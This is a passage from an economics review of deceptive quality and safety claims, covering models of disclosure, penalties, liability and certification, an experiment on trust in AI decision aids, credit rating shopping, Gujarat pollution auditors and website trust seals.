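In an experiment, researchers can set the quality of every product, so they know what a rational buyer should do. Erlei and colleagues recruited 330 people online and asked them to judge whether skin images showed cancer, whether a bank should approve a loan and whether a hotel review was genuine. Each participant made 30 decisions, and could either answer themselves or hand each decision to one of ten simulated AI systems. A correct answer earned 30 coins, worth about 10 cents, and participants learned after every decision whether the answer was right.

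Good systems were right 90% of the time. Bad ones were right 15% of the time according to the paper's calculation of expected earnings, but wrong 15% of the time according to another passage. Three, six or nine of the ten systems were bad, depending on the group. The pool changed after every decision, so nobody could find a good system and stay with it.

The groups also differed in what they could learn about each system:

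- With no disclosure, participants saw only the systems' names.
- With partial disclosure, they also saw whether a system had scored well on accuracy. Every good system had a high score, but so did a third of the bad ones, which performed well in tests and badly elsewhere.
- With full disclosure, they saw both the accuracy score and the quality of the data behind the system, which together identified the good ones with certainty.

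Fifty people took part in each of six conditions, which paired either no disclosure or partial disclosure with one of the three pools. Another 30 people had full disclosure and a pool with nine bad systems.

A high accuracy score works much like a safety claim that every good seller and a third of bad sellers make. The second column of the table uses Bayes' rule to show the chance that a system with a high score is good. The third and fourth columns compare partial disclosure with none, and the last combines the two. The odds and the shares of decisions are calculated from the paper's regression results and counts.

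| Bad systems in the pool | Chance that a high-scoring system is good | Change in the odds of choosing a bad system | Extra coins per ten decisions | Decisions handed to an AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 of 10 | 88% | −91% | 36 | 60% |
| 6 of 10 | 67% | −60% | 24 | 48% |
| 9 of 10 | 25% | −55% | 8 (not significant) | 33% |

Participants used the scores. When three of the ten systems were bad, participants earned 36 more coins with the scores than without them, equivalent to slightly more than one extra correct answer in ten. Even a score that many bad systems shared was useful, as long as bad systems did not dominate the market.

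But participants were poor at deciding whether to use an AI at all. With six bad systems in the pool, someone of average ability would lose 3 coins per decision by picking a system blindly and gain 3 by picking one with a high score. Participants should have used AI much more often when they could see the scores, but they did not. With nine bad systems, using even a high-scoring one was a bad choice for most people, yet participants still let an AI make a third of their decisions.

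Part of the reason is that they misjudged how common bad systems were. Those without any disclosure overestimated the number of bad systems when there were three and underestimated it when there were six or nine. Their estimates barely improved, although they saw the result of every decision. This is direct evidence against the rational models' assumption that buyers know roughly how many products are bad. The pattern doesn't fit complete naivety either, since these people were too suspicious in a good market as well as too trusting in a bad one. The second error is more dangerous when products are unsafe.

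Members of the group with full disclosure could see which system was right nine times in ten, but they used it for only 57.7% of their decisions. This cost them an average of 147 coins, or about a fifth of what they could have earned. They could not have been discounting a doubtful claim. Erlei and colleagues suggest overconfidence, a wish to stay in control and a lingering distrust of AI. Risk aversion, which they also mention, is a poor explanation, because every decision paid the same prize or nothing and the AI gave nearly everyone a better chance of the prize. The other groups' reluctance to use AI may therefore have had little to do with the quality of the systems. For the same reason, low adoption of real AI products does not prove that the public sees through their makers' claims.

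The experiment has other limits as a test of misleading claims. The scores were accurate but left something out, so it is closer to selective reporting than to false advertising. There were no human sellers whose motives participants could suspect, prices were fixed, and the stakes were a few cents. Feedback was also immediate, whereas buyers judging safety against rare failures would receive almost none, so their estimates of how many products are bad would probably be worse.

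### What naive buyers change in the models

Some models assume that buyers believe what sellers say. Rhodes and Wilson mention two of them, by Glaeser and Ujhelyi (2010) and by Hattori and Higashida (2012). In these models, false advertising raises profits and leaves buyers worse off, but it can increase total welfare because companies with market power sell too little and the advertising makes people buy more.

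In the earlier single-seller example, the seller of the low-quality product charges 0.5 and sells to half of the buyers if he is honest. If he persuades naive buyers that the quality is 0.3 instead of 0, he charges 0.65 and sells to 65% of them.

| | Honest seller | Quality exaggerated by 0.3 |
|---|---|---|
| Seller's profit | 0.25 | 0.42 |
| Buyer surplus | 0.125 | 0.016 |
| Total | 0.375 | 0.439 |

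The total rises because the extra customers get some value from a product that costs nothing to make. But nearly all of the buyers' gains go to the seller. The argument also fails for dangerous products. If the quality is −2, an honest seller would sell nothing, but if naive buyers believe the quality is 1.5, all of them buy, and the total is a loss of 1.5 per buyer.

Real markets probably contain both naive and rational buyers. Suppose that in the original example, where quality is 0 or 1.5 with equal probability, some buyers are naive and the rest are rational and know how many are naive. The seller cannot tell them apart and charges everyone the same price. The table's thresholds for the expected penalty follow from the model's assumptions, though Rhodes and Wilson do not consider this mixture.

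| Share of naive buyers | Penalty below which every low-quality seller lies | Penalty that stops all lying |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0.52 | 1.25 |
| 25% | 0.56 | 1.25 |
| 50% | 0.70 | 1.25 |
| 75% | 0.97 | 1.25 |
| 100% | 1.25 | 1.25 |

Rational buyers discourage lying because they trust a claim less when more sellers make it falsely. Naive buyers weaken this effect because they believe the claim regardless. As their share grows, the middle range of penalties, in which only some low-quality sellers lie, narrows and finally disappears. The penalty that stops all lying stays the same, since rational buyers also believe every claim when nobody lies. A regulator who sets the penalty that high does not need to know how many buyers are naive, but one who chooses a moderate penalty does, and there is no reliable figure in the evidence so far.

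Naive buyers also make things worse for sceptical ones. At a penalty of 0.6, rational buyers get an average surplus of 0.392 if all buyers are rational. If half are naive, every low-quality seller lies, and the price rises to 1.375 because naive buyers will pay more. Rational buyers' average surplus falls to 0.07 because most of them refuse to buy, and naive buyers lose 0.125 each. Reducing the naive share to a quarter would bring the lower threshold down to 0.56, so at the same penalty some low-quality sellers would tell the truth again. Teaching people to be sceptical can therefore help even those who already were, although only a penalty of 1.25 would make every seller honest.

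## Verification, reputation and liability as remedies

A seller who can prove that his product is good doesn't need buyers to trust him, and when proof is cheap, sellers of worse products can be forced to reveal the truth as well. When proof is expensive or impossible, a seller who lies may still lose customers or have to pay fines and compensation. Those losses depend heavily on whether anyone discovers the lie, which is the main difficulty with credence goods.

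### Unravelling, level by level

Suppose products are worth 10, 20, 40 or 80 to buyers, and all four kinds are equally common. Each seller can prove his product's worth at no cost. He may keep quiet, but he cannot fake the proof.

If every seller kept quiet, buyers would pay the average value, 37.5. The seller of the product worth 80 can do better by proving its value. The remaining products are then worth 23.3 on average, so the seller of the product worth 40 proves its value too. The last two average 15, so the seller of the product worth 20 does the same. Only the seller of the worst product is left, and buyers pay 10 for it. Buyers can work this out for themselves and offer 10 to any silent seller from the start.

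Grossman (1981) and Milgrom (1981) started the literature on this kind of disclosure. In Milgrom's paper, *Good News and Bad News*, buyers assume that any information a salesman withholds is unfavourable to his product.

### What stops unravelling

Proof usually costs money. The seller of a product worth 20 will not spend 12 to prove its quality, because he would keep only 8, and he can get 15 by staying silent. The table shows where unravelling stops at different costs of proof.

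| Cost of proof | Products whose sellers prove their quality | What buyers pay when a seller is silent |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 80, 40 and 20 | 10 |
| 12 | 80 and 40 | 15 |
| 30 | 80 | 23.3 |
| 60 | none | 37.5 |

Rational buyers still pay the right price on average. But when proof costs 12, they can no longer tell the worst product from the next one, even if the worst is dangerous and the next is only mediocre.

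Buyers may also not know what a seller could have disclosed. If they have never heard of a test, they won't wonder why a seller doesn't mention his results. Suppose they infer nothing from silence and pay 37.5. The two best sellers still prove their quality, but the other two keep quiet, and the worst product sells for nearly four times its value. Dranove and Jin (2010), in *Quality Disclosure and Certification*, review the evidence and report that unravelling often does not occur in practice.

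Some sellers disclose nothing because they never found out how good their product was. If half of all sellers lack test results and buyers cannot tell which half, a silent seller may have no results to disclose, and buyers pay 30 for his product. A seller with proof that his product is worth 10 can therefore stay silent and collect the same 30.

The law can make sellers disclose what they would prefer to hide. In Dranove and Jin's example, a 2000 US law required disclosure of cars' rollover risks, and this disclosure encouraged the government to set minimum standards five years later. They also cite Wilson (1982), who argued that such laws are hard to pass because the benefits are spread over millions of consumers, while the costs fall on a few sellers with a strong incentive to lobby against them.

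### The chance of catching a lie

Where sellers cannot prove quality in advance, authorities can punish false claims afterwards. As before, φ is the chance of detection times the seller's loss if caught. Rhodes and Wilson note that φ can also include the direct costs of making the claim, which might cover the expense of faking a test.

In their example with a single seller, lying ends when φ reaches 1.25, the whole gain from a lie that every buyer believes. If the fine is 5, the authorities must catch 25% of false claims to get there. If it is 2, they must catch 62.5%. This table gives the share of low-quality sellers who lie at other combinations, calculated from the model:

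| Chance of catching a lie | Fine of 1 | Fine of 2 | Fine of 5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| 25% | 100% | 100% | 0% |
| 50% | 100% | 20% | 0% |
| 75% | 50% | 0% | 0% |
| 100% | 20% | 0% | 0% |

Extra enforcement can appear useless until it passes a threshold. With a fine of 2, every low-quality seller still lies when the detection rate rises from 10% to 25%, because φ remains below 0.52. Raising the rate from 25% to 50% reduces the share who lie to 20%. A regulator who saw only the results of the first increase could easily give up too soon.

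A fine capped at 1 leaves a lying share of 20% even if the authorities catch every lie. The cap may come from a statute or from the company's inability to pay more than it owns. A fine with a fixed money cap also deters less as markets grow. If the market in the example doubled, the gain from a lie would double too, and every low-quality seller would lie even if sure to be caught and fined the maximum.

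Daughety and Reinganum point out that very large penalties may not be credible. This is a problem for a policy of investigating rarely and fining heavily, which would otherwise be attractive because investigations cost money and fines raise it. They cite Andreoni (1991), who found theoretical and empirical reasons to expect very large penalties to lower conviction rates in criminal cases. If the fine in the example doubled from 5 to 10 and courts responded by convicting 10% of liars instead of 25%, φ would fall from 1.25 to 1 and some sellers would start lying again.

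With credence goods, detection is usually the harder part to improve, because few buyers know they have anything to complain about. Authorities have to collect accident records or run their own tests, unless a substantiation rule lets them act simply because a seller has no evidence for a claim.

### Buyers who check for themselves

*Deceptive Advertising and Consumer Verification* considers buyers who suspect exaggeration and can search for more information before buying. Their ability to do so restrains sellers.

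In a simple example, a safe product is worth 100 to a buyer and an unsafe one 20, and half of all products are safe. Any product with a safety claim sells for 50, while a seller who admits that a product is unsafe gets 20. A buyer can pay 6 to check whether a claim is true. Checking saves her 30 if the claim is false, so it is worthwhile only if at least one claim in five is false.

If every unsafe seller lied, half of all claims would be false, so every buyer would check and the liars would sell nothing. If no one lied, buyers wouldn't bother to check, and lying would be profitable. The market settles where a quarter of unsafe sellers lie, making one claim in five false, and 60% of buyers check. A liar then sells to the remaining 40% and earns 20 per potential buyer, the same as it would earn by being honest.

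Checking therefore limits lying but cannot eliminate it, because buyers check only as long as there are enough lies to find. Cheaper checks reduce lying, and at a cost of 3, only one unsafe seller in nine lies. If the cost is above 15, no buyer checks, however many sellers lie. This is usually the case with a credence good, where finding out the truth might take a laboratory.

Checking also fails when buyers believe most products are safe. If 90% of products were safe and all unsafe sellers lied, only one claim in ten would be false, too few to justify spending 6 on a check. This may help explain the paper's finding that sellers are more tempted to lie when buyers have a good opinion of the market.

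*Pre-purchase Information Acquisition and Credible Advertising* shows that quality claims can be informative even when the seller faces no penalty for lying, provided that buyers can do some research before they buy. Research makes buyers differ more in what they are willing to pay, which makes it harder for the seller to capture the product's full value. But the buyers in this model research how much they themselves will value the product, which is easier to discover than the chance of a rare accident.

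When one buyer's findings are useful to all the others, each may wait for someone else to test the product. Suppose that a test costs 600 and that every unsafe seller in the example lies, so checking saves a buyer 15 on average. A thousand buyers would together save 15,000, 25 times the cost of the test, but none of them would pay for it alone.

The problem remains even when one person can afford the test. If the test costs 6, as before, and whoever tests the product tells everyone else, a buyer will pay for the test only if she thinks it fairly likely that nobody else will. If buyers decide independently and all follow the same strategy, the chance that no one tests the product is 16% with two buyers, 36% with ten and almost 40% with a thousand. The product is therefore less likely to be tested in a larger market, even though more buyers would benefit from the result.

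Dranove and Jin observe that a single report on a nationally sold product can reach millions of people, so publishing one is worthwhile when its total value to them exceeds the cost of collecting the information. Someone still has to pay the inspector, and an inspector paid by the seller may have reasons to please the seller.

### Losing repeat customers

In Nelson's account, customers punish a false claim by not coming back. According to Klein and Leffler (1981), the standard reference on when this works, a seller stays honest if the future profit he would lose by cheating is worth more to him than what he would gain. He must therefore earn more than his costs on honest sales, because a seller who only breaks even has no future profit to lose.

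Suppose that an honest seller earns a profit of *M* a year. Passing off a worse product as a good one adds *g* a year until buyers find out, and then they all leave for good. If the chance of discovery each year is *d* and the interest rate is *r*, honesty pays when

*d* × *M*/*r* ≥ *g*.

Here *M*/*r* is the value of all future profit, so the left side is an expected penalty that customers impose instead of a court. With an interest rate of 10% and a gain from cheating of 20 a year, the seller needs these yearly profits to stay honest:

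| Chance that buyers find out in a given year | Profit needed |
|---|---|
| 100% | 2 |
| 10% | 20 |
| 1% | 200 |
| 0.1% | 2,000 |

A profit of 2 is enough to deter a seller who could gain 20 by cheating if buyers would notice at once. If the harm is so rare that buyers have a 1% chance of noticing, the profit has to be 200, ten times the gain, and few products are that profitable.

Delay has a similar effect even if discovery is certain, because the cheat collects his gain every year and loses his customers only far in the future. If buyers find out after ten years, a seller needs a profit of 32 a year to stay honest. If they find out after 20 years, he needs 115. A seller who expects to leave the market before buyers find out has even less reason to stay honest.

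Buyers also have to connect the harm with the seller. Dranove and Jin mention car owners who cannot tell why their brakes wore out early, and hospital patients who don't know whether the staff caused a bad outcome. They add that experience helps little with things people seldom buy, such as open-heart surgery. A brand may help, either because a seller who cheats would lose the money invested in it, or because it reminds people which product they liked. Dranove and Jin consider it unclear which of these is at work. If brands work only as reminders, they help little when customers cannot tell whether the product was good.

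When buyers know that a kind of product caused harm but not which company made it, they may avoid the whole industry. If ten equal companies share the loss, the one that cheated bears only a tenth of it, so the total loss must be at least ten times its profit from cheating to deter it. Dranove and Jin suggest that industry-wide disclosure and licensing can stop members from free-riding on the industry's good reputation.

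Relying on reputation also conflicts with the argument for leniency in Piccolo and colleagues' models. In those models, buyers gain most from tolerated lies when competition drives the price down to cost, but at that price a good seller earns no profit and so has none to lose if his reputation suffers.

### Liability for injuries

A seller may also have to compensate people injured by its product. Some sellers voluntarily accept part of this burden by offering a warranty. Dranove and Jin note that warranties are common for cars and televisions but almost unheard of for hospital care. According to Daughety and Reinganum, warranties generally cover only repair, replacement or a refund, because a promise to pay for injuries would lead to costly litigation over whether the product caused them. The law therefore has to handle most compensation for injuries.

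Suppose the dangerous version of an appliance seriously injures one owner in 1,000 each year, and the safe version injures one in 100,000. If each injury costs 100,000, ten years of use cause about 1,000 in harm per dangerous appliance and about 10 per safe one. A maker who had to pay for all of that harm would save 990 in injury costs per appliance by making the safe version. The maker would therefore choose it even if it cost 300 more to produce and buyers knew nothing about safety.

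In practice, many injured people recover less than they lost or never sue. If only one in five received compensation, the maker would save 198 by making the safe version, which is less than the extra 300 it costs, so he would make the dangerous one. Courts could correct this by awarding five times the loss, much as a higher fine makes up for a low detection rate.

A seller who openly admitted that his appliance was dangerous would still owe ordinary compensation, so compensation does not specifically punish a false claim. *Punitive damages*, which a court adds to compensation to punish the seller, can target the lie. In Daughety and Reinganum's 1997 model of their effects, one or two sellers know how safe their products are, set prices and may make a safety claim. Buyers infer what they can about safety from the prices and claims, then decide whether to buy. Injured buyers can recover only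 part of their losses.

Without punitive damages, the model has no equilibrium that reveals product safety over a large range of possible safety levels. Buyers punish unsafe sellers somewhat, by being less likely to buy at certain combinations of price and claim, but this isn't enough to make sellers reveal the truth. Daughety and Reinganum calculate the smallest punitive damages that would be enough and find that they are lower when two sellers compete. This result is more favourable to competition than most of those discussed earlier, though competition only supplements the penalty.

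Enormous punitive damages appear to have no downside in this theory, because if they work, nobody lies and no court has to award them. But the doubts about very large penalties apply here too, so it is useful to know how small the damages can be and still deter lying.

Once sellers in this model reveal the truth, their safety claims tell buyers nothing they couldn't learn from the price. Sellers in Rhodes and Wilson's model could not signal quality through price because good and bad products cost the same to make. Liability makes the dangerous product more costly to sell, since its seller expects to pay more compensation. A buyer who knows how the law affects sellers' costs can therefore learn something about safety from prices, even if both products cost the same to manufacture.

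### When buyers take precautions

Compensation also changes how carefully people use a product. Guan and colleagues compare two liability rules. Under *strict liability*, the seller is responsible for the damage even if the buyer was careless. Under *comparative negligence*, the buyer and the seller share the loss according to how much the buyer's carelessness and the product's poor quality each contributed to it. Guan and colleagues find that strict liability leads low-quality sellers to be more truthful, while comparative negligence encourages deceptive advertising, even though it gives buyers a reason to be careful.

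If a seller falsely claims that an unsafe product is safe, a buyer who believes him takes fewer precautions and the product fails more often. Under strict liability, the seller pays for the additional failures. Under comparative negligence, the buyer's carelessness reduces the seller's share of the blame, so the lie costs him nothing extra, and in the model every low-quality seller lies.

Suppose an accident costs the buyer 100 and 40% of products are unsafe. Safe products never fail, while unsafe ones fail 80% of the time if the buyer takes no care. She can prevent failures by being careful, but each further reduction takes more effort than the last. Preventing half of them costs her 7.75, and preventing all of them costs 31. These numbers are illustrative, and the results under strict liability follow from the model's formulas.

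| Compensation the seller pays per accident | Unsafe sellers who lie | Accidents per 100 products |
|---|---|---|
| 25 | 100% | 19.6 |
| 40 | 50% | 16.5 |
| 55 | 0% | 13.4 |
| 80 | 0% | 23.7 |

If compensation were set at 55 per failure and every buyer believed a seller's lie, buyers would take no care at all. The product would fail 80% of the time, and the seller would pay an average of 44 per sale in compensation. An honest seller of the same product also loses 44 per sale, partly in compensation and partly because he has to charge less, so a seller no longer gains anything by lying.

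Raising compensation from 25 to 55 reduces accidents because more buyers of unsafe products learn that they need to be careful. Above 55, no sellers lie, so further increases only shift more of the loss from buyers to sellers, and buyers take less care as a result. There are over three-quarters more accidents at 80 than at 55.

Under comparative negligence, the same market has 15.5 accidents per 100 products, even though every unsafe seller lies. Buyers take more care under this rule because they bear the loss from any extra accidents they cause. In this example, strict liability is safer only if compensation is between about 45 and 60. Guan and colleagues likewise conclude that raising what sellers pay can reduce safety and leave buyers worse off, and that it sometimes benefits sellers.

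These results depend on precautions being most useful with unsafe products. If precautions worked better with safe products, a buyer who believed a false safety claim would be more careful, and sellers of unsafe products would lie under both rules. The danger of excessive compensation is also probably smaller for severe injuries than the example suggests, because money seldom makes up for them fully and people have other reasons to avoid them.

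A large enough separate fine for false claims can make sellers honest under either liability rule. Under comparative negligence, buyers would then know which products were unsafe and would still bear the losses caused by their own carelessness.

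## When a certificate can be trusted

A certifier, a third party that inspects a product or firm and publishes a verdict, can check a claim for buyers. But buyers rarely know how carefully the certifier worked, so a certificate can be another claim they cannot check. How much buyers should trust a certificate depends largely on which sellers find it worth having.

### What a certificate has to cost

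Let *F* be the cost of applying, which a seller pays whether or not he passes, and let *W* be the profit that a fully trusted certificate adds. A good product passes the test with probability *a* and a bad one with probability *b*. The certificate separates good sellers from bad ones if only the good ones find it worth applying:

*bW* ≤ *F* ≤ *aW*.

Suppose that a trusted certificate is worth 100, an application costs 20 and good products always pass. A bad seller with a 10% chance of passing would pay 20 for an average return of 10, so he does not apply. Once the test wrongly passes more than 20% of bad products, bad sellers start to apply. Buyers then trust the certificate less and it loses value, which at first keeps some bad sellers out. The table uses illustrative numbers and assumes that half of all products are good and that the certificate's value is proportional to buyers' belief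 in it.

| Bad products that the test wrongly passes | Bad sellers who apply | Chance that a certified product is good |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 0% | 100% |
| 20% | 0% | 100% |
| 22% | 45% | 91% |
| 25% | 100% | 80% |
| 50% | 100% | 67% |

No bad seller takes the test when its error rate is 20% or lower, so its mistakes do no damage, but by 25% every bad seller takes it. A certifier who relaxes a test slightly may therefore see no effect for years and then find many bad sellers applying.

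Bad sellers start to apply once the error rate exceeds *F*/*W*, so a more valuable certificate needs a more accurate test. If this one were worth 1,000, an error rate of just over 2% would attract them. A test that is accurate enough for a minor label may not be accurate enough once large contracts depend on it.

Raising the cost of applying to 50 would move the threshold to 50%, but only if applicants who fail also pay. If the certifier charges only those who pass, a bad seller risks nothing by applying, and the certifier has an incentive to be lenient. Edelman says in *Certifications and Site Trustworthiness* that tough rules are especially unlikely when certifiers earn a fee for each certificate they issue and nothing for rejecting an applicant.

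### A certifier without competitors

A certifier who makes no mistakes may still tell buyers very little. *Information Revelation and Certification Intermediaries* (Lizzeri, 1999) studies certifiers who learn a product's quality and choose how much to publish. In a class of markets, a monopoly certifier does best by revealing only whether quality exceeds some minimal standard, and it can still collect a large share of the total gain from trade.

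Suppose a certifier gives the same certificate to all four products from the unravelling example, which are equally common and worth 10, 20, 40 and 80 to buyers. Testing is free, and sellers have no other way to prove quality. Buyers learn nothing about quality from the certificate, so they pay the average value, 37.5, for a certified product. They pay only 10 for an uncertified one because they assume it is the worst. The certifier can then charge 27.5 for the certificate. Every seller is willing to pay, since he is left with 10 either way, and the certifier takes almost three-quarters of what buyers spend.

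The seller of the best product would pay for proof of its value, but the certifier earns more by refusing to provide it. If the certifier published exact values for a flat fee, it could earn at most 56.7, all from that one seller, which averages about 14 per seller in the market.

This result depends on buyers being suspicious of uncertified products. If no seller had a certificate, products would sell for 37.5 without one, and no seller would have a reason to buy the first certificate. Certificates could still be useful for safety. If the worst product were harmful, the certifier would earn more by rejecting it, and buyers would learn that a certified product was not harmful, which may be what they most want to know.

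Lizzeri also found that competition between certifiers can lead to full revelation. In the example, a rival could offer the seller of the best product an exact certificate at a price of 5, which would leave him with 75 instead of 10. If he switched to the rival, the unravelling described earlier would begin.

A monopoly certifier has more reason to be informative when sellers choose their quality. In the example, a seller keeps 10 however good his product is, so no seller would pay to improve his product. *Strategic certification and provision of quality* (2001) finds that a certifier raises quality when sellers can choose it, though not to the level it would reach if buyers were fully informed. But an informative certificate also tempts producers to bribe the certifier. *Opacity and honest certification* (2013) points out that they have no incentive to bribe a certifier who reveals nothing.

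### Shopping for a good rating

Credit rating agencies grade the risk that an investment will default, and the issuers pay for the grades. In April 2007, an analyst at one of the main agencies wrote that an investment "could be structured by cows and we would rate it". Many investments with the top rating, AAA, collapsed in 2007 and 2008.

*The Credit Ratings Game* (Bolton, Freixas and Shapiro, 2010) models an issuer who sees the rating an agency proposes and pays only if he wants it published. With two agencies, he can buy the better rating and suppress the other. Sophisticated investors allow for this, but naive ones, whom the paper calls trusting, do not. The naive investors might be pension fund managers whose pay barely depends on how the investments turn out.

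An agency in this model can also inflate a rating, but its reputation suffers if an investment it rated highly defaults. Agencies are therefore most likely to inflate ratings in a boom, when more investors are trusting and there are fewer defaults to expose the inflated ratings. They are also more likely to do it for issuers who bring them a lot of business.

In Bolton and colleagues' model, the market works less well with two agencies than with one for a broad range of parameter values, because the issuer has more opportunity to shop for a favorable rating. This is so even though two ratings could give investors more information than one. Unlike Lizzeri's certifiers, rating agencies do not commit in advance to a disclosure rule that buyers know, and trusting investors do not wonder what the issuer left out. Bolton and colleagues cite some evidence from Becker and Milbourn (2009), who found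 that the quality of corporate bond ratings declined as Fitch became a stronger competitor. That is a correlation, and quality may have declined for other reasons.

Ratings shopping can distort ratings even if every agency is honest. Skreta and Veldkamp argue in *Ratings Shopping and Asset Complexity* that issuers gain little from shopping when assets are simple, because agencies then give similar ratings. Agencies disagree more about complex assets, so the best rating an issuer can get is higher. Suppose an asset is worth 100 and each agency's estimate is equally likely to be too high or too low by the same amount. If the error is 1, the higher of two estimates averages 100.5. If the error is 20, it averages 110, even though each agency is right on average. With a third agency, the highest estimate would average 115.

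Investors who know how many agencies the issuer asked, and how large their errors are, can subtract the bias. Complexity therefore misleads rational investors only if they fail to notice it. An investor who thinks the errors are still 1 will subtract 0.5 from an average of 110 and overpay by 9.5, almost as much as a naive investor. In *Rating-Shopping*, Skreta and Veldkamp (2008) think this happened before the crisis, since prices would not have risen if investors had seen how complex the assets had become. They add that issuers who shop for ratings prefer complex assets because these give them a wider choice of ratings.

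### Pollution auditors in Gujarat

The Indian state of Gujarat has required audits of heavily polluting plants since 1996. Each plant hired its own auditor, who was supposed to visit three times a year, measure pollution and report to the state regulator. The penalties for cheating were severe on paper, but some auditors were evidently not taking all the readings. Plants paid about 24,000 rupees ($480) for an audit, while the measurements and visits for a typical textile plant would have cost about 40,000.

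Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013), in *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, ran a two-year experiment with the regulator on 473 plants. About half kept the usual system. For the other half, four things changed:

- The researchers assigned each plant an auditor at random.
- A central fund paid the auditor a fixed fee of 45,000 rupees, enough to cover the work and a small profit.
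- Engineers from independent colleges made unannounced visits to repeat a random 20% of the readings, usually within a couple of weeks. These visits were called back-checks.
- In the second year, pay depended on how closely an auditor's readings matched the back-checks. The most accurate half earned 52,500 rupees per audit and the least accurate quarter 35,000.

Near the end of the second year, the engineers also back-checked plants under the usual system, without warning the auditors. The table compares the two groups using the paper's regression estimates.

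| | Usual system | Reformed system |
|---|---|---|
| Readings within the legal limit, according to auditors | 85% | 67% |
| Readings within the legal limit, according to back-checks | 56% | 62% |
| Difference | 29 points | 5 points |

The false reports clustered just below the limit. For airborne particles, auditors under the usual system reported 73% of plants at between 75% and 100% of the limit. Back-checks found 19% of plants in that range and 59% above the limit. Reporting a figure slightly under the limit kept the plant out of trouble without attracting attention.

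Audit firms that worked under both systems at once were 18 percentage points less likely to report a reading as legal under the reformed system, so a tendency for better auditors to join it does not explain the result. But the reform did not end false reporting. Auditors in the reformed group still put 39% of particle readings just below the limit, while the back-checks found 14% there.

Plants in the reformed group also polluted less. About six months after the last audits, their average pollution was 0.21 standard deviations lower than that of the other plants, mainly because they released less into the water. Part of this difference came from a few extremely dirty plants under the usual system. When Duflo and colleagues limited the influence of the highest readings, the difference shrank to between 0.11 and 0.14 standard deviations.

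The share of readings within the legal limit barely changed, because the reductions came from the worst polluters. The regulator rarely threatened to close a plant or cut off its electricity when a reading was slightly over the limit, but it did so more than 70% of the time when a reading was over ten times the limit. Accurate reports reduced pollution where they made a serious penalty likely, and they would probably have had much less effect if nobody had acted on them.

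Duflo and colleagues introduced the four changes as a package, so the experiment cannot show how much each one contributed. Weaker evidence suggests that the bonus for accuracy had an effect, since reported pollution in the reformed group jumped by about 0.26 standard deviations, relative to the trend, when the bonus began. They estimate that the reform cost $1,300 per plant and brought benefits of $7,300, but call these figures far from definitive.

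### When the certified are worse

A certificate is useful if good sellers are more likely to have it than bad ones, even if it doesn't separate the two perfectly. Under that condition, seeing the certificate raises a rational buyer's opinion of a product. *Adverse Selection in Online "Trust" Certifications* (Edelman, 2009) tested whether privacy seals on websites met even this condition.

He compared the members of two seal programmes, TRUSTe and BBBOnLine, with about half a million popular websites. He judged which sites were trustworthy using data from a company called SiteAdvisor. SiteAdvisor gave each site a separate email address to see how much junk mail arrived, and installed the programs each site offered to check them for spyware.

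| Seal | Sites with the seal | Untrustworthy among them | Untrustworthy among sites without it |
|---|---|---|---|
| TRUSTe | 924 | 5.4% | 2.5% |
| BBBOnLine | 287 | 1.0% | 2.5% |

A visitor who knew these figures should have trusted a site less if it displayed the TRUSTe seal. BBBOnLine did better, perhaps because applicants had to join a local Better Business Bureau and have a satisfactory record of handling complaints. But only three of its members were untrustworthy, so the difference from other sites could be due to chance.

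TRUSTe could attract the wrong applicants for two reasons. First, its checks were weak. It relied mostly on sites' own descriptions of their practices, and Edelman reports that it had revoked only two certificates in ten years. Second, a dubious site may gain more from a seal than a good site does. Suppose a seal costs 20, adds 10 to the profit of a famous site that visitors already trust, and adds 100 to the profit of an unknown site that sends spam. If the certifier passes 90% of bad applicants, the spammer applies and the famous site does not, so the separating condition holds in reverse.

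Rational visitors would learn to ignore such a seal, and sites would stop paying for it. Edelman suggests that it survived because some visitors were naive or slow to learn. Its first members were reputable companies, and their reputation may have benefited later members. By his measure, none of the 28 members in January 1998 was untrustworthy, compared with 3.4% of the 1,554 members in January 2006. But he had no record of sites' past behavior, so he judged earlier members by their later conduct.

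The study has other weaknesses. SiteAdvisor marked sites down for junk mail and unwanted advertising software, which TRUSTe's rules did not restrict in the same way, so a site could obey those rules and still fail SiteAdvisor's test. Edelman, who sat on SiteAdvisor's advisory board, argues that visitors take a seal as a general sign of good conduct, so the broader test is the relevant one. Complicated sites might also fail more often because there is more to test, but TRUSTe members still did worse when Edelman compared only sites with sign-up forms or downloads.

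TRUSTe (2006) rejected the study's conclusion. It described its process as rigorous and said that 12% of applicants were not certified and that all the others had to change something before they were. This does not settle whether the study was right, because 12% would be far too few if most applicants were bad.

### Voluntary safety marks

Voluntary certification usually leaves uncertified products on sale but changes what buyers think of them. Creane, Jeitschko and Sim show that certification can make the market for uncertified products collapse and leave society worse off. In their model, most of this damage comes from the effect on the market rather than the cost of certification.

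An invented example shows how a safety mark could have this effect. Three kinds of product are equally common:

| Product | Worth to a buyer | Cost to make |
|---|---|---|
| Very safe | 100 | 55 |
| Fairly safe | 60 | 45 |
| Poor | 20 | 25 |

With no mark, every product sells for the average value of 60, and the total gain from one of each is 55. Suppose a maker can prove his product's safety for 20. The maker of the very safe product does so and sells it for 100. The other two products are worth 40 on average, so buyers will pay only 40 for either, which is less than the fairly safe one costs to make. Its maker could prove its safety and sell it for 60, but he would keep only 40 after paying for the proof. He stops production, and the maker of the poor product soon follows, because buyers now offer only 20. The total gain falls to 25. Even without counting the cost of the proof, it falls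 to 45.

The loss comes from a decent product disappearing, and it has to be weighed against the harm that the poor one does. If each poor product also caused 40 of damage to people other than its buyer, the total gain without the mark would be only 15, and the collapse would be an improvement. Creane and colleagues' warning therefore applies less to markets where the worst products are dangerous.

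Certifiers also have to decide how much detail to publish. *Coarse Grades* notes that Underwriters Laboratories, which tests products for safety, gives a pass or fail and typically keeps the exact results confidential. Similarly, the voluntary American Energy Star label shows only that a product meets a standard, while the compulsory EnergyGuide label gives its exact energy use.

Vague grades can be useful in a voluntary scheme because more sellers take part. In the earlier example, when exact proof cost 12, only the two best sellers bought it, and buyers could not tell the worst product from the next one. Suppose the certifier instead charges 12 for a mark that means "worth at least 20". Buyers pay 46.7 for a marked product, so all three eligible sellers buy the mark, and only the worst product lacks it. Buyers can no longer tell a product worth 80 from one worth 20, but they can now identify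 the worst product, which is useful if it is dangerous.

The drawback of a pass-or-fail certificate is that a maker gains nothing by exceeding the pass mark. If products that pass still differ greatly in risk, buyers need more detail.

### Who pays, who picks and who checks

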